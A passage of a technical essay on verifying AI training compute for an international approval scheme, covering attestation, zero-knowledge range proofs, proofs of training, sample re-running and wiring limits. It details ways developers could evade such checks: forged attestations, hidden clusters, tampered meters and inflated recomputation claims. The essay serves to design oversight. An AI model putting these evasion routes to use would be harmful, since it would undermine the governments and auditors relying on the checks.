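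The attestation does not cover the switches that connect the chips. Yin and Wang found that a user could not verify the switches' control software or the routing tables that determine where data goes. The operator of the machines controls both. In an approval scheme, the operator may well be the developer, so keyholders could not confirm from the attestation where the data went.

Larger protected groups are already on sale. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform extends the protection to a rack of 72 AI chips, which Nvidia lists as in full production. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection among those chips and its 36 ordinary processors. But 50,000 chips would fill about 700 such racks, and neither of the Blackwell papers measured traffic between separate servers. An attestation for the whole run would have to combine reports from every rack and show that the racks had exchanged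 data only with each other. The technology does not yet do this by itself, but the receipts in the flexHEG design are one way to add it.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) deals with training that protects the people whose data a model learns from. It describes running all of this training inside a protected environment as often impractical. Instead, a small protected program on an ordinary processor hands the heavy calculations to unprotected AI chips and repeats a random sample of them to check the answers. A metering scheme could use the same method to confirm that the chips did the work the developer declared, even on older chips with no confidential mode. The method would not reveal other work that the chips did in between.

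Undeclared work is a problem for full protection too. An attestation covers one protected environment, and Gloria Z warns that the operator can start a second, unmonitored one on the same machine. In the study's example, a data centre has 10,000 chips that each do $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. If 1% of that capacity went uncounted, it would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, the strict threshold in MIRI's treaty, in less than four months. Reaching $10^{26}$ FLOP would take more than 30 years, so uncounted work matters much more under a strict treaty than under the thresholds governments have used so far.

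### Attacks on the hardware and software

Researchers with physical access to a machine have repeatedly forged its attestations. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can be done with less than $1,000 of equipment, and that work can pass Nvidia's check while running without protection. In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed a newer physical attack that affects Intel and AMD processors and can forge attestations on Intel's.

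Intel and AMD do not intend their products to protect against such attacks. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who can rely on the provider's guards and locked doors to keep attackers out. But a developer that runs its own data centre employs the guards itself, and may have months alone with the machines and a good reason to report a false total.

An attestation doesn't show who has the machine, either. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains that a protected machine in someone's basement can produce a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related weakness found by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and other researchers. A user can check a genuine server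 and then unknowingly connect to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

The location of the protected environment affects which side a break-in would harm. If the environment is in the developer's building, a developer that breaks in can read only its own usage record, but keyholders may receive a false total. If the developer sends the record to an environment in a keyholder's building, the keyholder can be more confident about the program but might break in and read everything. A developer that fears a foreign keyholder would therefore insist on keeping the environment in its own building, which is the arrangement that the keyholder would have the most reason to distrust.

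Many failures do not require an attack on the hardware. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Andrew Miller, 2026) reviews companies that use protected environments to answer AI queries without seeing what their customers write. At Phala, where Yin and Wang work, a breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the protection worked, but an attacker exploited flawed code inside it and ran malicious software for parts of three days in November. The attestation would have been accurate, because it identifies the code but does not show whether the code is safe.

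Outside review did not catch these problems reliably. Volunteers had examined NEAR AI's software for months and noticed part of the weakness, but missed the two steps the attacker used. Between March and November, four volunteer reviews of another service, Venice, including one by Miller, overlooked a flaw in its encryption. A metering program could be far smaller than the software that runs a chatbot, and so easier to check, but keyholders would want professional auditors to examine it before anyone relied on it.

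### Trusting the chip maker

Even with perfect code and a locked building, the scheme would still depend on trusting the company that made the chip. That company certifies the signing keys, so it could sign a report about software that never ran, without using a chip. The certificates come mainly from three American companies, Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing their hardware the biggest obstacle to using these environments in AI governance.

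The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for every processor they ship, but calls this speculative. If they do, the US government could demand the keys in a national security letter, which the recipient is forbidden to disclose. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. A Chinese developer might worry that American agencies could access the usage record in its protected environment, and a Chinese keyholder might worry that those agencies could help an American developer sign a false total. Neither could rule this out by examining the chip, because Intel and AMD keep much of the design and manufacturing secret.

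The software around the processor can be just as hard to inspect. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its protected machines but not the source code, according to the same review, so outsiders cannot rebuild the firmware and confirm that it does what Google intends. Some security components, such as OpenTitan, now have open designs, and Gloria Z notes that a few have reached commercial products. An open design lets rival governments look for flaws and hidden functions, but they still have to verify that the factory built the chip to that design.

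Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG hardware to be fully open, with every party satisfied that the supply chain is secure. Even then, they expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, because nobody could justify fully trusting a new device before it had been widely used. Inspectors would need a register of the chips' owners and locations. Whoever held that register would know the developer's sites and roughly how many chips it had, both of which a signed total leaves out.

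## Zero-knowledge proofs of staying under a threshold

With a zero-knowledge proof, keyholders don't have to trust the processor that adds up the readings, as they did in the previous section's designs. The meters still sign their readings, but the developer adds them up on any computer it likes and sends each keyholder a short file containing the proof. Keyholders can check the proof on their own computers to confirm that the total is within the threshold, without learning the total or any individual reading.

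Suppose a developer claims that a run's total $X$ is no more than the threshold $T$. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give three properties that a proof of such a claim needs:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest developer can convince an honest keyholder.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no developer can convince an honest keyholder.
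- Zero knowledge: the keyholder learns only that the claim is true.

Strictly speaking, cryptographers reserve "proof" for methods that are sound even against a cheat with unlimited computing power. The methods below assume that the developer can't solve a certain mathematical problem, and many of today's digital signatures rely on the same assumption.

### Sealing the readings

Keyholders need the readings in a form they can calculate with but not read, which commitments provide. A commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can tell what number it contains, and binding, so that its owner can't later open it to a different number. A plain hash is binding, but it doesn't hide a number that is easy to guess.

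A Pedersen commitment avoids this by mixing the reading $x$ with a secret random number $r$:

$$C = g^x h^r$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are fixed public values, in practice points on an elliptic curve. Such values are easy to multiply together, but it is infeasible to recover $x$ from $g^x$. The exponents wrap around to 0 when they reach $q$, a prime number of about $10^{77}$.

For every possible $x$ there is some $r$ that gives the same $C$, so even a keyholder with unlimited computing power could not work out the reading from the commitment. The binding property is weaker because it depends on the developer not knowing the exponent $s$ for which $h = g^s$. A developer that knew $s$ could open a commitment as any number it liked, so designers usually derive $h$ from a hash of some public text, so that nobody knows $s$. If somebody learned to calculate $s$ in 20 years' time, developers could start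 to cheat, but the old readings would stay secret.

When keyholders multiply two commitments, the exponents add up:

$$g^{x_1}h^{r_1} \times g^{x_2}h^{r_2} = g^{x_1+x_2}\,h^{r_1+r_2}$$

Suppose three meters each cover part of a cluster and count in units of $10^{24}$ FLOP, so a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP is $T = 100$. The random numbers in the table are kept small for readability, but real ones have up to 78 digits.

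| Meter | Reading | Random number | Signed commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7 | $g^{20}h^{7}$ |
| 2 | 35 | 12 | $g^{35}h^{12}$ |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | $g^{30}h^{5}$ |
| Product | 85 | 24 | $g^{85}h^{24}$ |

Each meter signs its commitment and gives the reading and the random number only to the developer. The keyholders receive the three signed commitments, check the signatures and do the multiplication themselves. This gives them a commitment to the total, $X = 85$, which they can't read and the developer can't change.

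### Proving that the total is small enough

The keyholders then divide $g^{100}$ by the product:

$$\frac{g^{100}}{g^{85}h^{24}} = g^{15}h^{-24}$$

The result is a commitment to the slack, $T - X = 15$, and the developer has to show that the slack is not negative. The arithmetic wraps around at $q$, like a clock, so it has no negative numbers. If the readings had come to 120, the slack of $-20$ would become $q - 20$, which takes 256 bits to write. The true slack of 15 is 0001111 in binary. Seven bits can represent any number from 0 to 127, which includes every valid slack from 0 to 100 but not $q - 20$. The developer therefore proves that the slack fits in seven bits.

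The simplest range proof works bit by bit. The developer commits to each of the seven bits separately. The keyholders raise these commitments to the powers 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and multiply the results. The developer chooses the random numbers so that, if the bits encode the slack, the product equals the commitment the keyholders calculated.

The developer must also show that each commitment contains a 0 or a 1. Otherwise it could put $-20$ in the first one and zeros in the rest. If the bit in a commitment $C$ is 0, then $C = h^r$. If the bit is 1, then $C/g = h^r$. So the developer has to show that it knows the exponent $r$ for either $C$ or $C/g$, without revealing which. For a single public value $A = h^r$, it can show this in four steps:

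1. The developer picks a random number $k$ and sends $K = h^k$.
2. The keyholder replies with a random number $e$, the challenge.
3. The developer sends $z = k + er$.
4. The keyholder checks that $h^z = K \times A^e$.

A developer that could answer two different challenges for the same $K$ could calculate $r$ from its two answers. A developer that doesn't know $r$ can therefore prepare for only one of about $10^{77}$ possible challenges. The keyholder learns nothing about $r$, because anyone can forge a record that looks exactly like a real one by choosing $e$ and $z$ first and then calculating $K = h^z / A^e$. The real exchange is convincing only because the developer has to send $K$ before it sees $e$.

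To hide the value of the bit, the developer runs this exchange for $C$ and $C/g$ at once and forges the one whose exponent it doesn't know. To forge an exchange, the developer has to pick its challenge in advance. The two challenges must add up to the number the keyholder sends, so the developer can't pick both in advance and can forge only one exchange. The keyholder sees two valid records and can't tell which is the forgery.

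In practice, the developer replaces the keyholder's challenge with a hash of everything it has sent so far, which it can't steer towards a convenient value. It can then produce the whole proof without waiting for anyone, and the same file works for all five keyholders. Designers can easily get the hashing step wrong. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a widely used range proof, credits Jim Miller with finding a critical vulnerability in how an earlier version described this step.

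### Size and speed

A bit-by-bit proof grows in proportion to the number of bits. The method of Bünz and colleagues treats the bits as one list and repeatedly folds it in half, using a random challenge to combine the halves. Each fold adds about 64 bytes to the proof, and a list of 64 bits needs six folds. Bünz and colleagues measured the times in the table on a single thread of a laptop processor slowed to 2 GHz.

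| Proof | Size | Time to make | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-bit range | 482 bytes | 3.7 ms | 0.9 ms |
| One 64-bit range | 675 bytes | 29 ms | 3.9 ms |
| 32 ranges of 64 bits each | 996 bytes | 0.8 s | 61 ms |
| 512 ranges of 64 bits each | 1,253 bytes | 12 s | 0.8 s |

An 8-bit proof is enough for the example, but a real scheme would count in finer units. In units of a billion FLOP, a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP becomes $10^{17}$, which needs 57 bits, so the 64-bit proof would be enough. A developer with 512 runs could show that they were all under the threshold with a proof of little more than a kilobyte, plus one commitment for each run. *Bulletproofs Shorter Proofs for a Privacy Enhanced Distributed Ledger* describes a later method that reduces the 64-bit proof to 576 bytes.

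The signed commitments take up far more space than the proof. Each commitment and its signature take roughly 100 bytes, so if the chips in the example cluster signed a commitment to each of their 4 billion minute-by-minute readings, the keyholders would receive about 400 gigabytes. Bünz and colleagues' laptop checked an ordinary signature in 86 microseconds, so checking all 4 billion would take it about four days. A keyholder could also divide the number of commitments by the number of minutes to get the number of chips, 50,000, which the scheme was supposed to hide.

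Each meter could instead add up its own readings and sign one commitment for the whole run. The keyholders could then check all the signatures in about four seconds, but the number of signatures would reveal the number of chips. A trusted device in the building could hide that number by multiplying the chips' commitments and signing only the product, though keyholders would have to rely on it to include every commitment. Alternatively, the developer could prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid signature from every meter on a list, but the proof would be larger and slower, and someone would have to vouch for the list.

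### Electricity bills without the readings

Cryptographers worked out most of this protocol for household electricity billing. Smart meters take a reading every half hour or so, which lets suppliers charge more at busy times. The readings also reveal when people are at home, when they eat and sometimes when they pray. Rial and Danezis (2010) report in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* that privacy concerns had already held up a compulsory roll-out of the meters in the Netherlands. They show that suppliers can calculate a bill without the detailed readings, which most people had assumed were necessary.

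In their design, the meter makes commitments to each reading and its time, signs them together with a counter that goes up by one each time, and passes everything to the customer. The customer's computer calculates the bill and sends the supplier the amount, the signed commitments and a proof that the amount is right. If the supplier already knows which price applies to each reading, the customer doesn't even need a zero-knowledge proof. The supplier raises each commitment to the power of the price and multiplies the results. Suppose a customer uses 2 units at 10 pence, 1 unit at 30 pence and 4 units at 10 pence:

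$$C_1^{10} \times C_2^{30} \times C_3^{10} = g^{90}h^R$$

The customer reveals the 90 pence and the combined random number $R$, and the supplier checks that they fit. Apart from the signature, this is all the supplier has to check, according to a 2016 overview from Microsoft, where Danezis worked. The check is also fast enough that one processor core could handle the whole United Kingdom's bills in 12 days, according to slides in OWASP's *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014).

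Keyholders could weight different kinds of computation in the same way. For example, the rules might count an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. The meter would commit to the two counts separately, and the keyholders would give the 16-bit count twice the weight. Since a commitment to zero looks like any other, the keyholders would not learn whether the developer had trained in 8 bits.

The design can also handle prices that vary with usage. In Rial and Danezis's example, the first 3 units cost 2 each, the next 4 cost 5 each and further units cost 8 each, so 9 units cost $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 5 + 2 \times 8 = 42$. The supplier mustn't learn which price band a reading falls into, so the customer proves in zero knowledge that it lies between the limits of some band in the signed price list. This takes a range proof like the one for a compute threshold, except that it hides the limits as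 well as the reading.

Rial and Danezis point out a weakness that a compute meter would share. Unless the supplier knows how many readings to expect, the customer can leave off the last few without the counter exposing the gap. The supplier can easily work out the number if the meter takes a reading every half hour. For meters that report irregularly, Rial and Danezis suggest having the meter also sign the number of readings at the end of each billing period. Chips that developers switch on and off between jobs would probably need this.

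The other weakness is that a supplier that provides the meter could set the meter's random number generator in advance, so that it knows every $r$. It could then try plausible readings until one matched the commitment. A foreign keyholder that helped to design a compute meter could do the same to a developer. To prevent this, Rial and Danezis have the meter sign the plain reading and pass it to the customer, who commits to it using their own random number and proves that the commitment contains a number the meter signed. This requires one more proof of a signature for each reading, which a developer worried about a hostile keyholder would presumably accept.

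Both versions keep the meter simple because it never calculates a bill. *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum, 2011) goes further by moving the commitments and the proof into a separate plug-in component. A simple meter is easier to inspect, and the scheme's operators can change the rules without replacing the meters.

### Solvency without the balance sheet

Bitcoin exchanges had a problem closer to the developer's. They hold coins for customers, who have to trust that the coins are still there. Mt. Gox, the largest exchange until 2014, lost most of its customers' funds. In 2013, the programmer Greg Maxwell had proposed a way for exchanges to prove that they could pay everyone, but it revealed their total holdings and Bitcoin addresses. According to *Provisions*, a Princeton CITP blog post by one of the researchers who later improved on Maxwell's method,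 exchanges gave this loss of privacy as a reason for not using it and relied on trusted auditors instead. Developers might do the same if keyholders asked them to reveal too much.

*Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) presents a proof that reveals neither the exchange's totals nor its addresses. The balance of every Bitcoin address is public, but the owner usually isn't. The exchange picks a large set of addresses that includes its own, and publishes a commitment for each one. The commitment contains the address's balance if the exchange has the private key, and zero if it doesn't. The exchange proves in zero knowledge that it followed this rule, and the product of the commitments is a commitment to its total assets.

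The exchange also publishes a commitment to what it owes each customer, and the product of these commitments is a commitment to its total debts. Dividing the product for its assets by the product for its debts gives a commitment to the difference, which the exchange uses to prove that its assets cover its debts.

Range proofs are essential here because the exchange compiles its own list of customers. Suppose it owes three customers 50, 30 and 40 coins but has only 100. It could invent a fourth customer with a balance of $-25$, which would lower its apparent debts from 120 to 95. Dagher and colleagues therefore require a range proof for every balance. A developer could try the same trick by inventing a reading of $-40$, but the reading would need a meter's signature.

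Bünz and colleagues calculate that an exchange with 2 million customers would publish almost 18 gigabytes under the original system, including more than 13 gigabytes of range proofs. Their method would shrink those range proofs to less than 2 kilobytes. Applying it to the other proofs as well would bring the total to about 62 megabytes, nearly all of it the customers' commitments.

No proof can show that the list of customers is complete, so Provisions relies on customers to check it. Each customer receives the secret number for their own entry and can check that the published list contains the right balance. An exchange that leaves customers out risks being caught if any of them checks. Dagher and colleagues also propose an extension to stop exchanges from hiding each other's losses by lending coins when a proof is due.

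### Proving the training itself

These proofs are about numbers that somebody has already signed or published. For the compute threshold, the last step is one range proof per run, which takes the same few milliseconds however large the run was. A developer might also want to prove that its chips carried out the run with exactly the data and method it declared to the keyholders, which would help show that the run is the one they approved. But such a proof has to account for the arithmetic inside the run, so it takes vastly more computation.

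*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why these proofs need so much computation and memory. AI chips get their speed from special circuits for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers of between 31 and about 256 bits, and until recently they didn't use those circuits. The proving program also has to keep track of every intermediate value in the calculation. In one system, proving a single fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters took a total of 2.9 terabytes of chip memory, and it fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the program handled one layer at a time.

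Most progress so far has been on inference, the use of a finished model. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens, or about 2.6 tokens a second. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) still described the computation required by existing methods as prohibitive.

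In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that an answer came from a particular set of weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it handles 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. That is about 40 times as fast as zkLLM on a model 30 times as large. However, FlashProve ran on a newer chip, and only some of Maverick's parameters are active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

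Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with AI pacing requirements. In an approval scheme, they could support the developer's account of what its other chips are doing. For example, a developer that says half its chips are answering customers could prove a random sample of the answers. If the overhead is measured against the cost of producing the answer, proving one answer in a hundred would add 70% to 95% to the cost of serving customers, and proving one in a thousand less than 10%.

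Training is harder to prove, because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the parameter update. Published systems mostly deal with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Xia and colleagues report that one of them, VeriLoRA, takes two to four minutes to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, so a fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps would need five to nine hours of proving. The finished proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in less than a fifth of a second.

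The following table applies three overheads to the example run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, which takes 58 days and costs about $390 million at the rental price used earlier. The half-million figure is a 2025 estimate by Mauricio Baker and colleagues for proofs of training. The other two come from FlashProve and VeriLoRA, and nobody has shown that a full training run could match either.

| Overhead | Time on the same 50,000 chips | Cost |
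|---|---|---|
| 70 to 95 times | 11 to 15 years | $27 billion to $37 billion |
| 1,000 times | 160 years | $390 billion |
| 500,000 times | 79,000 years | $195 trillion |

### Proving a sample of the training steps

A developer could avoid most of this overhead by proving only a sample of the work. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes a plan for this. Before training, the developer commits to its data, its starting weights and a description of the procedure. During the run, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, and a device that the auditor controls hashes the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer repeats each one on its own chips and proves that selected values match both the hashes and the declared procedure.

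The auditor doesn't need to check every value in a step. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks all miss them is $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$. The proof for one step of a model the size of Llama 3 405B would still keep 1,024 chips busy for about seven hours, by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures. The developer can do that work outside the run. The overhead on the run itself would be an estimated 2% to 10%, mainly because the chips would have to do their arithmetic in a fixed order so that the developer could repeat it exactly.

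The plan includes a compute limit that the developer declares at the start. Each step's proof adds that step's FLOP to a running total and shows that the total is still below the limit. The total counts the operations in the declared procedure, whereas a meter counts what the chip did. The proofs could therefore confirm the size of the declared run without relying on the chip's counters, but they would not count unrelated work on the same chips.

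Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is about three years away. Their design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres, which rules out many of today's largest runs. Nobody has proved a full backward pass in the number formats that AI chips use, even for a model with a million parameters. The team calls this the riskiest part of the plan and says that failure there would force a redesign. FAR.AI's report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) mentions researchers at the University of Birmingham who also want to prove how much compute a training run used.

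### What a proof of training gives away

A zero-knowledge proof hides the secret inputs to a claim, but the person checking the proof must know the claim itself. A claim that the signed readings add up to no more than 100 reveals nothing about how the developer trains its models, but a claim that particular weights came from particular data by a particular procedure may reveal the procedure. Akgül and colleagues' system proves that the developer followed a declared training program from a public starting model. That suits a company trying to reassure its customers, but a frontier developer may regard the program as its most valuable secret. Baker and colleagues likewise warned that proofs of training would expose the model's architecture.

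Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues try to solve this by making the description of the procedure a secret input as well. The auditor sees only its hash, and a public program checks each step against the hidden description. They concede that an outsider could still work out the number of layers and the approximate size of the model. Keyholders would also learn less, because they could confirm that the developer followed its plan but not whether the plan was sensible.

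A proof can also be about the trained model instead of the training process. Xia and colleagues describe a system for proving that a hidden model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving most of the computation for one 512-token test took 131 seconds, and the proving time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. Such a proof might help keyholders who care about what a model can do, but it contains no information about how much compute the training used.

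### Attested computation as a substitute

Running an agreed program in a trusted execution environment can support the same claims with less computation. In 2024, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft and colleagues proposed this alternative to zero-knowledge proofs and called it confidential computing proofs. Training on Asad and Grunseid's protected chips ran at nearly full speed, whereas VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a step as to run it.

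Getting that speed requires trusting the chip's maker and hardware that researchers have repeatedly broken. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require that trust. It also protects the developer better, because the developer can produce it on its own machines with software of its choice, and someone who broke into the keyholder's office would get only the commitments and the proof.

Attestation is the only one of the two methods that is practical at full scale today for verifying claims about how a developer trained a model. There is little reason to use it to check the final sum against the compute threshold, since a range proof takes 29 milliseconds. An approval scheme could sensibly use both. Secure hardware would sign the meter readings, a step no proof can replace, and the developer would use zero-knowledge proofs for everything after that. Flaws in the software that adds up the readings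 could then no longer falsify a total, though flaws in the metering hardware still could.

### False and missing readings

The proof's soundness covers only the numbers inside the signed commitments. Suppose the developer in the example has tampered with the second meter so that it registers 35 when its chips did 70. The true total is 120, which is over the threshold, but the commitments still multiply to a commitment to 85, and the proof passes every check. The result would be the same if all three meters were accurate and a fourth group of chips, with no meter, had done the other 35.

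The smart-meter designs don't use cryptography to ensure that readings are correct either. An executive summary from Microsoft (2016) says suppliers would rely on tamper-evident hardware for this, as they do with conventional meters. A household normally has one supply line, and the supplier installs the meter on it, whereas a compute scheme has to cover tens of thousands of chips in buildings that the developer may own and guard.

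The counter on each meter helps keyholders notice gaps in the readings from meters they know about, but it can't show whether every chip has a meter. An exchange that omits a customer from its list risks that customer checking, but a developer owns the chips it omits, so nobody outside the company has a reason to check for a missing one.

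## Checking a report whose contents are hidden

A keyholder who receives only a yes or a no cannot spot anything odd in the underlying figures. A full usage record might show that chips supposedly answering customers were as busy at four in the morning as during the day, or that two jobs slightly below the threshold ran one after the other on the same chips. Minimal reports, signed totals and zero-knowledge proofs hide those clues along with the trade secrets, so they could make cheating easier.

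Keyholders lose less than it seems by not seeing the full record. Nobody can read 25 billion readings, so they would have to search the record with a program, and a program can do the same search without showing them the data. The clues are also weak. A record of chips and minutes doesn't show whether the second job started from the first job's half-trained model, and two jobs of the same size may be unrelated.

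However, a fixed program finds only the kinds of cheating its designers foresaw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two alternatives. Human auditors can follow up a suspicion with a new test, but they must see intermediate results, which may contain secrets. AI auditors could also design new tests, and the developer could insist on wiping their memory afterwards, but in 2025 it was unclear when they would be capable and reliable enough. The two sides could also agree to reveal a fixed amount of extra detail, such as which declaration looked suspicious.

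### Adding up the declared work

In compute accounting, a checker compares the work a developer declares with the work its known chips could have done. It is one of four checks into which Baker and colleagues divide the whole task:

- the developer really did the work it declared;
- that work complied with the rules;
- the known chips did no other large job;
- the developer has no large cluster that the checker doesn't know about.

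A cheat will target the weakest check, so strengthening the other three adds little. Small violations of several kinds can also add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by setting the limit for each check at half the overall threshold.

The simplest way to do the accounting is in chip-hours, which a checker can count with an electricity meter on each server:

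$$\text{explained chip-hours} = \frac{\text{declared FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per chip-hour} \times \text{assumed utilisation}}$$

Suppose the example cluster of 50,000 chips spends 58 days, or about 70 million chip-hours, on a declared run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. The cluster's true utilisation is 40%, but the checker doesn't know this and assumes 50%, which Baker and colleagues say training runs commonly reach. At that rate, the declared run would have needed only 56 million chip-hours. In the other 14 million, the chips could have done $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold.

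This developer has hidden nothing and is less efficient than the checker assumed. But if it had five such clusters, the unexplained work would total $1.25 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, enough for a forbidden run. Assuming a lower utilisation would clear the honest developer, but it would also let a very efficient one hide some of its work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the checker could help the developer reach the assumed efficiency. Rival governments may object, since this means sharing engineering know-how.

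Whoever does this accounting sees the chip-hours and the size of every declared job, which is much of what a developer wants to hide from a rival. This doesn't have to be a keyholder. The auditor Lifland proposes for companies' compute allocation reports would already have these figures, and could tell keyholders only whether the unexplained remainder was below the threshold. If the meter readings were signed, a range proof could replace the auditor's arithmetic, but the auditor would still have to check that the declared jobs were real.

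### Repeated operations

The result also depends on what counts as an operation. During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP when its chips did $1.5 \times 10^{25}$.

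The formula $6ND$ and a counter on the chip can give different totals that are both correct, because the formula counts each necessary operation once and the counter includes repeats. Repeating the entire forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, or a third, so an extra 50% is rather high. If keyholders accepted that much for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, a developer that falsely claimed to have repeated operations could use $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for undeclared training. Two such claims would hide $10^{26}$ FLOP, enough for a whole undeclared run at the threshold.

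Baker and colleagues propose a cap on the ratio of operations performed to operations needed. A cap of 1 would ban repeated operations, which would make training considerably less efficient. It wouldn't reduce the efficiency of chips used to serve customers, because ordinary use of a finished model has no backward pass and so doesn't need repeats.

The rules must also specify whether the threshold applies to the operations a run needs or to those the chips' counters record. At Scher and Thiergart's ratio, a run that needs $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations is recorded as $1.2 \times 10^{26}$, so only the recorded count puts it above the threshold.

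### Re-running a sample in a shared cluster

Adding up declarations is useful only if they are true. An early design for testing them comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. It has four steps:

1. Built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and the model's weights at regular intervals.
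3. Inspectors pick chips at random, and the developer matches each saved copy to a transcript, using hashes.
4. The two sides together repeat short stretches of the training and check that the transcript really leads to the saved copy.

Random sampling works well here because a hidden run needs many chips. If a developer used 5,000 of its 50,000 chips for a hidden run, and each of those 5,000 had saved a copy, a random sample of 44 chips would miss the run only about 1% of the time ($0.9^{44}$). Shavit assumes that the developer will cheat only if it can still appear compliant, so even a single detection would be a failure for it.

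Repeating a sample of the work takes far less compute than the original run. Suppose a developer saved its model 10,000 times during a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, and 5% of the stretches between saves were false. Repeating 90 stretches chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of missing every false one. Those 90 stretches are 0.9% of the run, which a cluster of 1,000 chips could repeat in 26 days.

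The repeat also addresses the concern about split runs. A genuinely new run starts from random weights, and Baker and colleagues list several tests for this. If a job starts from other weights, the developer has to show where they came from, and the checker can add the earlier job's compute to the total. The checker could not do this with the full usage record, which doesn't contain the weights.

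The cluster needs the developer's code, data and weights, so both sides must trust it. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the checker's side supplies the chips, guards them against tampering and operates them. The developer's side controls the outer room, where it blocks unauthorised cables and radio signals, supervises the operators and makes sure they carry nothing out. Scher and Thiergart say that such a cluster could report only whether the declaration was correct.

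In principle the checker learns only one bit, but the check puts some of the developer's most valuable files in a room with people who work for someone else. Scher and Thiergart warn that in some futures a government might guard this code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. For a related check that also requires access to code, they suggest that inspectors could live on site and have only limited contact with their home country. Operators of a shared cluster could live under the same restrictions, which would keep them well separated from the keyholders.

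The work is also hard to repeat exactly. Results vary slightly between types of chip, and even between two runs on the same chip, so the checker has to tell normal variation from fraud. Using the developer's own type of chip reduces the variation, but if that type has a hidden function, it could falsify the check too. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that imitating the chip in software on other hardware would be about 10,000 times slower.

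Reinforcement learning is even harder to check. One of the stronger defences against a false transcript is to make the developer train on its data in a random order it did not choose, which is impossible when the model generates its own training data during the run. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and a new way of forging transcripts might defeat them.

### Limits on the wiring

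For chips reserved for answering customers' requests, a checker can rule out large training runs without inspecting any code. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing these chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Working alone, a group of 128 of the example's chips would need about 62 years to do $10^{26}$ FLOP, and the slow connections prevent it from working efficiently with other groups.

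*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers a limit of 100 kilobits a second to be achievable with a year's preparation. A group could still send about 3,000 tokens of text a second at that rate, but the corrections exchanged after one training step of a trillion-parameter model total about 2 terabytes, which would take five years to send.

The checker needs only physical inspections and cameras to learn how many chips there are and how the developer has connected them. This makes the job easy to give to somebody other than a keyholder. However, the limits would hinder models that produce images or video, and new methods of training over slow connections could make the limits useless. The outgoing text might also carry hidden messages. The same post suggests recalculating the outputs to check for them, but says this is unlikely to reduce them to below 1% of the traffic.

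### What a power meter can rule out

A meter on the power supply reveals less about the developer than a transcript does, and the developer's software can't alter its readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a developer could run without contradicting such readings. It assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran, which somebody would have to establish by other means.

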